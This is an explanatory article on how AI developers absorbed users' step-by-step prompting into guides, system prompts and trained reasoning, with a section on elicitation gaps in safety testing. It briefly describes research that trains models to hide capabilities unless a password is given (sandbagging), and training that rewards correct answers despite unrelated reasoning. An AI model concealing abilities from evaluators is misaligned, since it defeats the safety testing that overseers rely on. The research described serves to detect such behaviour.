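# How AI developers turn users' prompting techniques into guides, default prompts and trained behaviour

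## Prompts, default instructions and training: where a user's technique can end up

A large language model is a program that continues text. A person types a request, called the prompt, and the model produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Since 2020, people outside the companies that build these models have repeatedly found ways to word prompts that get better answers from the same model, such as asking for the intermediate steps of a calculation. Many of these techniques later appeared in the developers' own manuals, products and training. Absorption is the step by which a technique that users had to apply themselves becomes official advice, a default instruction, a tool or trained behaviour. "Users" here means anyone outside the developer who works with a released model, including game players, hobbyists, application builders and academic researchers.

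Most prompts include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user never sees. The developer, or a company building an application on the model, places it before the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web, desktop and mobile apps put one at the start of every conversation with Claude, its family of models. It supplies current information, for example about Anthropic's products, and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. The model processes the system prompt and the user's message as one text to continue.

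### Why wording changes the answer

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which teaches it general patterns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that has seen enough 19th-century Romantic poetry to recognise new poems in that style and write more of them. In post-training, developers then train the model further on chosen examples and scored attempts to shape how it responds. According to the report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

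Write x for all the text that stands before the answer, and θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The model gives an answer with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ the probability

P(y | x; θ) = P(y₁ | x; θ) × P(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)

The prompt appears in every factor, so changing one sentence in it can shift every token of the answer. Each token the model writes also becomes part of the condition for the next one, so an instruction that leads the model to write something useful early can improve everything after it. This probably explains much of the benefit of a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer).

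Other effects of wording are harder to explain. One reasonable guess is that a carefully phrased question helps because it resembles text in which careful answers followed. But nobody can work out from the formula how much a given sentence will help a given model, so people find out by trying. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, so users can try far more prompts than developers can. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) noted that users had already been more creative in drawing out new abilities than developers expected. Users also found new failures. Years after the release of GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction.

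### Four routes into the product

Suppose a pharmacist notices that an AI assistant mixes up milligrams and micrograms in dosage calculations, and that most of the errors disappear when she adds the sentence "Write the unit beside every number before you calculate." She posts the trick on a forum. The assistant's developer would then have the same options that real developers have.

The developer's easiest option is to add the sentence to its prompting guide, the official advice it publishes on how to write instructions for its models. This doesn't change the model. In the formula, x changes only for users who read the guide and remember to follow it, and everyone else keeps getting the same errors.

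If the developer writes the sentence into the app's system prompt, every user gets it from their next conversation on, even when they ask for something unrelated, such as a sonnet. The instruction takes up space in each conversation and may worsen responses where it isn't relevant, though the developer can delete it as quickly as it was added. It also applies only within that app. Anthropic's updates to Claude's system prompt, for instance, do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model directly. A hospital that has built its own dosage calculator on the API still gets the old errors unless its programmers add the sentence to their own prompt.

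A tool can be more selective. The developer might add prompt rewriting (software that changes or expands a request before the model acts on it), so that the sentence is added only when the request contains quantities. Or it might set up the harness (the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and decides when it runs again) to reject any answer containing a bare number and request a new one. The pharmacist doesn't need to know that the sentence exists. But the feature helps only people who use the tool, and if it is a button, they also have to press it.

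Training changes the model's parameters, θ. The developer gives the model thousands of dosage problems with the sentence attached, collects the answers, and trains the model to give the same answers without the sentence. Researchers call this context distillation. Older models don't change, but once the hospital moves to the new one, its calculator gets the units without asking for them. A user who dislikes the habit can't delete it from the new model and has to write an instruction against it. Training has worked well for some techniques. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes post-training methods that teach step-by-step reasoning as highly effective.

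However, a trained model can still depend on a prompt that outside users do not have. *Augur* (2026) studied a system that simulates reactions to product and policy changes. Three versions of the Qwen3 model scored between 54.5% and 72.7% with the finished product's prompt. With a generic prompt, the same models produced actions outside the five permitted ones, and their accuracy collapsed. The version trained for the product fell furthest, from 73% to 0%, because its training had tied the output format to the product's prompt. Much of the drop came from incorrect formatting rather than poor judgement, and light training for one application differs from a large developer's post-training.

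Something comparable happened to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation grows too long (compaction), and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The benchmark's official harness was generic and did neither. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) advises programmers who use the API to switch on the same settings that OpenAI uses in its products.

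### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under ordinary use and its score under the best method of drawing out its ability:

elicitation gap = score with the best known method − score under ordinary use

Suppose the pharmacist's assistant solves 62 of 100 dosage problems from the bare question and 74 with the units sentence. With the sentence, a calculator and a majority vote over five attempts, it solves 81. The gap between the bare question and the best method is 19 points, and the sentence alone accounts for 12 of them. The developer then trains the habit into its next model, which solves 75 from the bare question and 83 at best, so the gap is 8. If a user later finds a method that solves 90, the gap grows to 15 even though the model has not changed.

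A measured gap is a minimum because the model's full ability is unknown. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on methods for drawing out hidden abilities, avoids this problem by using models whose full ability the experimenters know. It trains language models to conceal a capability unless the prompt contains a password, then measures how much of that capability each method recovers without the password.

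How much a technique adds to a model's score also depends on what counts as ordinary use. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, OpenAI measured 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. That 25-point gap applies to anyone who calls the model through a generic harness, but not to someone working in Codex, where both settings are already on. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the benchmark, reports a similar comparison for a later model on a separate, semi-private set of games. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserved reasoning and used compaction, a gap of 35.9 points. At low effort the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, a gap of 80.5 points. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as a way to compare models under one minimal interface,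 and the other as a way to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. It has undertaken to publish both sets of results.

Anyone who tests a model before release risks measuring only the lower score. Suppose the 100 problems concerned something hazardous and the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that solved 80 of them. A tester who asks plainly records 62 and clears the model without those safeguards, and a few months later users are getting it to solve 81. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives this risk as the main reason for the work. The institute's techniques include prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The protocol cites research in which such methods improved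 performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would.

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the researcher Andy Matuschak points out that the paper on chain-of-thought prompting came out 19 months after the paper that introduced GPT-3, so during that time a public model was far more capable than people thought. He takes this as a sign that reliable evaluation before release may not be possible.

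Regulators have asked for the best available effort instead. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced by *AI Act Documents*, commits its signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation when they assess the most serious risks. They must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might plausibly misuse the model, and the tools and software with which they expect customers to run it. These standards are sensible, though testers can only match techniques that exist at the time of the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this duty with what developers disclose, which includes varying the computation available in cyber-attack tests and allowing five attempts at a task in some weapons-related tests. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, also makes elicitation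 experiments a regular step in planning an automated evaluation.

Academic practice is laxer. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning was on or off. Reasoning models are those that a developer has trained to produce a chain of thought without being asked. In their view, a claim about capability that omits the method of elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "evaluation gap" for a different problem, which is that tests can overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

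### Dating a technique, and tracing it

Four dates place the absorption of a technique in time:

- First public use by users: the earliest dated post, transcript or paper in which someone outside the developer applies the technique to a released model.
- First official advice: the earliest dated guide, documentation page or company post that recommends it.
- First default: the day from which one of the developer's products applies it without the user's asking, through a system prompt or a tool. A button that the user has to press does not count.
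- First trained behaviour: the release of the first model that does it with no instruction, by the developer's own account or in outsiders' tests of the bare model.

If the pharmacist posted her sentence in March 2024 and it appeared in the guide in November 2024, in the app in June 2025 and in a trained model's behaviour in February 2026, the three routes took 8, 15 and 23 months. Real dates are usually less certain, and each is best read as "no later than". Matuschak's 19 months are the gap between two papers, so any informal use in between would shorten the delay. Developers edit their guides in place, so it may be unclear when a piece of advice was added. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of its core system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so an instruction may have been a default for some users before it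 appeared in public.

It is hardest to establish when a technique entered a model's training, because the model might pick up a habit from forum posts in its training text without anyone at the developer choosing it. A default and a trained behaviour can also arrive on the same date. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 9 November 2026 list Claude Fable 5.2 with "always-on adaptive thinking", which varies the amount of reasoning with the task and also applies to programmers using the API.

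Even four firm dates would establish only the order of events. The pharmacist posted before the guide appeared, but the developer's staff may have noticed the mixed-up units in their own tests, or both sides may have read the same article. The staff may even have used the sentence for a year before anyone published it. A credit in the guide, or an employee's statement that the idea came from users, would be better evidence. If the guide names a customer and reports its results, that shows the developer was learning from the customer's experience, though the customer might have got the technique from somebody else. Odd wording that reappears in the official text is only suggestive. The absence of a credit proves nothing either way, since companies have little reason to credit sources in a guide.

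Acknowledgements also need careful reading. OpenAI's post on ARC-AGI-3 ends by thanking the benchmark's makers for the "analysis that inspired us to take a closer look". ARC had examined the failures of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI followed its example with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that outsiders prompted the investigation, but no evidence that they supplied the remedy, since OpenAI was already using both settings in its own products.

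## Step-by-step reasoning from game players to official advice, 2020 to 2023

In the text adventure game AI Dungeon, the player types what a character does or says, and a language model continues the story. In July 2020 paying subscribers could choose the Dragon setting, which ran on GPT-3, a model OpenAI had described in a paper only weeks before. OpenAI gave direct access to a limited group of applicants, so for many people the game was the easiest way to try the model.

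Some players tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, which it did badly. In OpenAI's paper, it scored 29.2% on multiplying two two-digit numbers, even with solved examples in the prompt. According to *Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, players found in July 2020 that GPT-3 could often get such problems right if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the solution one step at a time.

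### The surviving posts

Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists three anonymous items from 2020 from 4chan, an image board with a video games section. In one, players talk to Holo, the "Wise Wolf" of a Japanese fantasy series. Another is a screenshot of arithmetic in a scene with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, which summarises Alex Reisner's April 2026 Atlantic article about the story, the players asked a character to solve a maths problem and explain it step by step, and the model did both while staying in the role. One player found this natural because a model built on human language would need to be talked to like a person.

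The earliest exact date in the directory is 17 July 2020, when a user named kleptid posted two tweets, one of them about teaching GPT-3 to check possible answers in a brute-force loop. Users had therefore begun using the technique publicly by then, about seven weeks after OpenAI's paper. For nearly all of Matuschak's 19-month gap between papers, the ability was public knowledge, but only on a games board and among a circle of GPT-3 enthusiasts.

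Screenshots are weak evidence of how well the method worked. AI Dungeon let players discard a response and generate another, and people share the attempts that succeed. A player with a 20% chance of a correct answer on each try has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one in five tries. It is also unclear which model wrote some of the text. According to a Twitter thread quoted in *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a collection of notes for GPT-3 users, the first response to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2, to deter people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API.

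The posts can still show that GPT-3 could produce correct worked solutions. Gwern's rule is that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Only a controlled test could establish how often the method worked and on which problems.

### One multiplication, two ways

If a prompt ends with "17 × 28 =", the most likely continuation is a number, so GPT-3 starts writing one. It runs the text through the same 96 layers for every token, however hard that token is to get right. It therefore has to work out the beginning of the answer, 476, in a single pass, whereas most people would calculate two products and add them. It may well write a wrong number of about the right size, such as 456.

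Now suppose the prompt ends with a patient tutor who has just begun to explain the problem. The model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 8 is 136, and that 340 + 136 is 476. Each of these steps is easier than multiplying 17 by 28 directly. When the model reaches the addition, 340 and 136 are already in the text, so it doesn't have to compute them again.

With x again standing for the prompt, write s for the written steps and a for the answer. The probability that the model writes these steps and then this answer is

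P(s, a | x) = P(s | x) × P(a | x, s)

When the steps are right, the second factor is close to 1, because only an easy sum remains. The difficulty is now in the first factor, the probability that the model writes correct steps. As a simplification, Gwern assumes that the model gets each of n steps right with probability p, so it solves the whole problem with probability pⁿ. With five steps, 90% accuracy per step gives 59% overall, and 99% gives 95%. He guesses that the same improvement on plain prompts might take a model more than ten times larger.

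This is a toy calculation, as he says, because it treats the steps as independent and ignores the chance of catching a mistake. But it suggests why the trick appeared with GPT-3 and not with smaller models. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time would get five in a row right only 8% of the time, and guessing the answer may work as well.

Gwern offers an explanation, which he labels as speculation, for why GPT-3 didn't write out steps unprompted even though they help so much. He suggests that the model has no working memory that it can keep updating for as long as a problem needs, so it must use its own output instead. But people rarely show their work in ordinary text, so a model that imitates such text goes straight to the answer and guesses. A worked solution becomes more likely when the prompt includes a character who has been asked to explain. Later theory supports the part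 about memory. Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model of fixed depth can write out steps to solve some problems that it cannot solve in one pass.

Reisner's article, as summarized by Lara Translate, gives a more modest explanation. In this account, the model imitates the many worked solutions in its training data, and the steps help because they add context, much as a detailed question gets a better answer than a vague one. I see no conflict between the two accounts at this level, because the context the steps add includes intermediate results.

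### A list added up in pieces

The LessWrong post *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* describes a longer experiment from the same period. According to Lara Translate, its author was Zach Robertson, then a young computer enthusiast, who presented the work in September 2020. Robertson used AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. He first asked the model how to do it, and questioned its muddled first answers until he had a usable procedure. Then he split the work between two copies of the game. One removed the first number from the list, and the other added that number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, after he had regenerated two responses that weren't answers. Before each total, the model restated the sum, as in "The result is 9 plus 3 which is 12."

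The model had trouble with larger numbers. In one run, it gave no answer to 455 + 38. In another, it answered 483, and its output included a statement that it had remembered to carry. After Robertson explained the carry and gave the correct answer, 493, the model got 278 + 56 and 245 + 76 right, but it answered 1241 for 115 + 23 because it carried a 1 when there was nothing to carry. Written steps can lead to wrong answers in this way because the model builds on a wrong step as readily as on a right one.

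Several readers, including one with a paid account, failed to reproduce the results. Robertson replied that they may have given up too quickly and that he had almost quit several times himself. Another reader worried that people would be most impressed by cases where the human did much of the work and hid it in the context. That criticism is fair here, because Robertson chose how to divide the problem and carried the results from one copy to the other. His post is therefore better evidence for breaking up a task by hand than for a model that reasons on request. He called the general idea "un-original", though he knew of no earlier implementation.

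### Three papers measure the effect

Academic researchers ran controlled tests of step-by-step reasoning between November 2021 and May 2022. In *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues (2021) gave models a "scratchpad", a space for intermediate results before the answer. They mostly trained the models on examples that showed every step of adding long numbers, evaluating a polynomial or running a short computer program. For polynomials, they also tried putting examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them.

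In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei and colleagues tested prompting without further training. They wrote out solutions to eight word problems in plain English and placed the problems and solutions before each new question. The comparison prompt gave only the answers to the same eight problems. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that usually take two to eight steps. Like Gwern, they found that the benefit appeared only in very large models.

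In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima and colleagues removed the examples as well. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning, then asked for the final answer in a second prompt that included that reasoning. They tested this on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems.

The scores that people usually quote from these papers are as follows. They describe models that developers have long since replaced.

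| Paper and method | Test | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues, examples in the prompt | Polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Nye and colleagues, after training | Polynomials | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Wei and colleagues, eight examples, Google's PaLM | GSM8K | 18% | 57% |
| Kojima and colleagues, one sentence, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues, one sentence, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |

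The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and tests differ. But Kojima and colleagues also tried eight worked examples on text-davinci-002, which raised its GSM8K score to 48.7%. Its elicitation gap was therefore at least 38.3 points, and a five-word sentence accounted for 30.3 of them. Their MultiArith result may slightly overstate the sentence's benefit, because they compared alternative wordings on that same test and this one scored best. The sentence also gave no clear benefit on commonsense questions.

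Wei and colleagues ran two further checks on why the steps help. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it more tokens to compute with but no written reasoning to use. In the other, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Neither did noticeably better than the plain prompt. For these models, the reasoning had to be written out before the answer to help, and extra computation alone was not enough.

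In 2022 one sentence was enough to make a model reason step by step, whereas the players of 2020 had needed a scene and a character. This was probably because the first GPT-3 only continued text, while OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, which made some of the fictional setup unnecessary.

### The first official advice

OpenAI's Cookbook, a public collection of guides and sample code for programmers, has a page on techniques to improve reliability. The page is dated September 2022, about 26 months after kleptid's tweets but only four months after the paper by Kojima and colleagues. It recommends "Let's think step by step", reports that the phrase raised accuracy on MultiArith from 18% to 79%, and credits Kojima and colleagues. It also covers the worked examples of Wei and colleagues and several ways of splitting up a task.

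In June 2023 OpenAI published a broader guide to best practices for its GPT models. One of the guide's six strategies was to give the model "time to think", which OpenAI compared to a person who can't multiply 17 by 28 instantly but can work it out. OpenAI advised programmers to have the model reach its own solution before judging someone else's, such as a student's homework answer. It also suggested an "inner monologue", in which the application hides the reasoning and shows the user only the result.

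In 2023, Anthropic also advised programmers in its documentation to ask Claude to think step by step, though the month is harder to establish. Reasoning models, which need no such request, came later.

### The dispute over credit

The usual account starts with Google. IEEE Spectrum, for instance, credits a team there with introducing chain of thought in 2023, though the paper by Wei and colleagues appeared in 2022. Gwern's account starts with the players and describes EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and then several academic teams as "rediscovering" the technique. He uses the quotation marks himself, which leaves open whether the later groups knew of the earlier work.

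Both sides can be right about different things. The idea of having a neural network write out its steps is older than AI Dungeon. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling and colleagues (2017) had already trained a model on algebra problems with written explanations, and Wei and colleagues cite that work as a forerunner. The players seem to have been first to get the behaviour from a released general-purpose model through wording alone. The academics added evidence that it worked across many problems and models, and a recipe that anyone could repeat. The recipe mattered because Robertson's readers couldn't get his prompts to work.

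It is harder to say whether the players influenced the academics. Their discovery spread beyond the games board. One GPT-3 user who was trying to make the model count the ones in a string of digits gave an AI Dungeon example as the inspiration, and Gwern publicised the trick on his widely read GPT-3 page. But Nye and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, cite research on written solutions that offers a simpler explanation for their work. Both groups more likely rediscovered the trick independently.

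The case for influence is stronger with Kojima and colleagues. They took one of the wordings they compared, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", from *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) by Reynolds and McDonell, who belonged to the community of GPT-3 experimenters and cited Gwern's collection in the paper. So Kojima and colleagues knew of at least one phrase from that community, though this doesn't show that they got their own phrase from it.

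OpenAI's 2023 guide and Gwern both use the phrase "inner monologue", but that proves little, because the phrase is common and Google researchers had already used it as the title of a 2022 robotics paper. The Cookbook page is more informative because it cites its sources, which are academic papers. If the players' discovery reached OpenAI's official advice at all, the citations support only one route, from Gwern's collection to Reynolds and McDonell, then to Kojima and colleagues, and then to the Cookbook.

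## Step-by-step reasoning trained into models

In September 2022, OpenAI's Cookbook advised programmers to ask for step-by-step reasoning in their prompts. Researchers were already looking for ways to train models to write out their steps even when the prompt contained only the question. Some of their methods train a model to copy the behaviour of a prompted model directly. Others use a prompt only to produce training material, then discard the prompt.

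### Copying the prompted model

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) introduced context distillation, a way to make a model behave without a prompt as it does with one. The 4,600-word prompt contained fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, but nothing about reasoning.

Training a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from prompting it with that text, because training makes the model more likely to produce the text itself rather than what would follow it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model trained on the list doesn't predict 64 straight away, though it can continue the count if the prompt starts one.

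To get the second effect, the original model (with weights θ₀) reads the prompt C followed by some ordinary text X, and the experimenters record the probabilities it gives to each next token. They then train a model that sees X without C to give the same probabilities, by minimising

L(θ) = D_KL( P(X | C; θ₀) ‖ P(X; θ) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. It is zero only when the two agree.

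Suppose C is "Work through it step by step" and the text asks for 17 × 28. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the answer can begin only with the word "First" or with a number. With C, the original model gives "First" a probability of 0.8 and a number 0.2. Without C, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss therefore starts at 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training moves the probabilities without C to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.03, and the model now usually begins with its working even without C.

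The real procedure makes this comparison at every token. At each one, Askell and colleagues stored the 50 most likely next tokens and grouped all the others together. Half of their texts were general training data, and half were questions and answers from the Stack Exchange sites. A simpler variant, used in the earlier dosage example, trains on the prompted model's finished answers and ignores the probabilities.

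On many of the tests, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, so the distilled model was at most slightly worse. This is good evidence that a long prompt can be trained into the weights with little drop in performance. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the loss measures only agreement with the prompted model, so the distilled model also learns any mistakes in the prompted model's reasoning steps.

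### Learning from worked solutions

A more direct approach is to train the model on questions with written solutions. The training minimises −log P(s, a | x; θ), where x is the question, s the steps and a the answer, as before. This makes both the steps and the answer more likely for similar questions. Ling and colleagues and Nye and colleagues had both used this approach. The drawback is that somebody has to write the solutions, or a program that generates them.

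In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung and colleagues (2022) trained Google's models on more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. Only nine of their datasets contained written reasoning. Training without those nine made the models worse at step-by-step reasoning, while including them made the models better. "Let's think step by step" also began to help PaLM on hard problems where it had not helped before, though users still had to supply the phrase.

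Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found a way to have the model write nearly all of the solutions itself. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner, and the method repeats four steps:

1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt and have the model attempt every question in a large set, writing its reasoning before its answer.
2. Keep only the attempts that end in the known correct answer.
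3. For each failed question, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep the reasoning if it gets there, and delete the hint from the record.
4. Train the original model on everything kept, then start again with the newly trained model writing the attempts.

One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the hint that "grocery cart" is correct, the model only has to explain why groceries would be in a cart before checkout. After training, it should be able to produce such an explanation without the hint.

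STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues, appeared in March 2022, two months after the paper on chain-of-thought prompting by Wei and colleagues. To build a training set for commonsense questions, Zelikman and colleagues started with the same ten questions that Wei and colleagues had used in their prompt, and lightly edited the reasoning. Both groups were researchers, and neither was building a product for the public.

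The base model was the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt, 60.0% after training on the answers alone and 72.5% after STaR. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone. On GSM8K, the corresponding scores for GPT-J were 3.1%, 5.8% and 10.7%. The loop can build only on successful attempts, and the smaller GPT-2 couldn't get started even on arithmetic.

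The filter in step 2 checks only the answer, not the reasoning. Suppose a model can work out 30 of 100 five-way multiple-choice questions and guesses at the other 70. It will get about 14 of the guesses right, so about a third of the 44 solutions that pass the filter will contain reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer. Zelikman and colleagues found such solutions, including some that merely restated the question's description and asserted that the chosen answer fitted it. Drawing more varied attempts to get more correct answers made the problem worse, because more lucky guesses passed the filter. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main baseline, describes how reinforcing accuracy alone also often makes the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right.

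### Training the steps away

All of these methods produce a model that writes more before it answers, which takes more time and money. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried to keep the benefit without the extra writing. They prompted Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat to answer each of a set of questions several times using an elaborate method. When the runs agreed closely enough, they kept the final answer, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give that answer immediately.

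In one test, the model had to join the last letters of several words, so "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". It got 30.0% right when it answered directly, and 44.5% when it rephrased the question in one call and answered in a second. After training on the results of the two-call method, it got 98.0% without any rephrasing. A control experiment suggests why the trained model did so much better than the method it learned from. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered for agreement in the same way, and that alone raised the score to 69.5%. Practice on consistent answers to this one kind of puzzle could therefore account for 39.5 points of the 68-point gain.

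A second test gives better evidence for the method. The model reads which people flipped a coin and must say whether it is still heads up. It scored 56.1% when answering directly and 77.2% when it rephrased the question first. After distillation, it scored 75.7% without rephrasing, keeping nearly all of the gain. Training it on its own direct answers instead left it at 54.5%.

However, Yu and colleagues could not distil complex maths that needed a chain of thought. This fits Li and colleagues' proof about what a model can do in one pass. If a model needs to write out the steps to compute the answer, training can't remove them. To build step-by-step reasoning for maths into a model, a developer had to train it to write the steps without being asked.

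### Rewarding correct answers

OpenAI did this on a large scale with o1, which it announced on 12 September 2024 and first released as a preview. OpenAI said it had improved o1's chain of thought with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US competition for strong school mathematicians, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI didn't publish the details of its training method.

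The Chinese developer DeepSeek published much of one in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model that had only learned to continue text. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program gave each solution one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags, with equal weight. The training then compared each solution with the other 15:

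Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here rᵢ is the total reward for solution i. A positive Aᵢ makes that solution more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose correctness and format each earn a reward of 0 or 1, all 16 solutions have the right format, and four are correct. The four correct solutions earn a total of 2 each and the others earn 1, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

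Zelikman and colleagues showed that STaR's filter approximates a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones score 0. STaR discards the wrong attempts, while DeepSeek's method also trains on them, making them less likely. Neither method requires anyone to grade the individual steps, so the model can find a line of reasoning that no person wrote down.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back over its own work, often after writing "wait". Some of the growth in length came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps. Both length and performance jumped at that point.

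DeepSeek presents this as a model that learned to reason without being taught how, which is fair only as a description of the content of the reasoning, because the template around every training question told the model to reason first. The template described a conversation in which "The assistant first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* states openly that the template required this order, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, describes the prompt as constraining the output to a reasoning format. Under the scoring assumed above, a correct answer without the tags would earn no more than a wrong answer with them.

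So R1-Zero shows how much training can improve reasoning that a prompt has already started, not that a model would discover written reasoning from rewards alone. The template resembles the AI Dungeon players' scenes of 2020, probably because R1-Zero, like the first GPT-3, started out only continuing text. DeepSeek may never have heard of the players, but its paper's introduction cites Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues, and mentions "Let's think step by step".

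R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, its model for general use, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected solutions. It also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. Finally, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on worked solutions, as earlier methods had, but took the solutions from R1.

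The date of the first trained behaviour depends on how strictly one defines it. In *When Do You Need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen and colleagues found in April 2023 that ChatGPT often wrote out its steps on arithmetic problems unprompted, and that adding the usual request for steps no longer helped there. They suspected that OpenAI had trained it on such problems with written reasoning. On that evidence, a released model had the habit less than 33 months after kleptid's tweets of July 2020 and at most seven months after the Cookbook page. OpenAI first made reasoning the main purpose of a model's training with o1-preview, 50 months after the tweets.

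### What the phrase still adds

Once a model writes out steps without being asked, a request for them can only change how it does so, which isn't always an improvement. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) reported a small test of this on GPT-4, which had to predict how people would judge a robot's behaviour. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4 only sometimes wrote its reasoning before giving a score. At other times it gave a score and then justified it, or gave no reasons at all. A firmer instruction made it reason before scoring, but its scores matched people's judgements less well than with no such instruction.

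Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test at the Wharton School, published that June as *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In one condition they told the model to think step by step, in another they told it to answer directly, and in a third they gave neither instruction. They asked each question 25 times under each condition, which matters because a model may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

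For older models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt usually beat the direct one on average. The gain was 13.5 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 2.9 points and its o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The step-by-step prompt made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer to answer.

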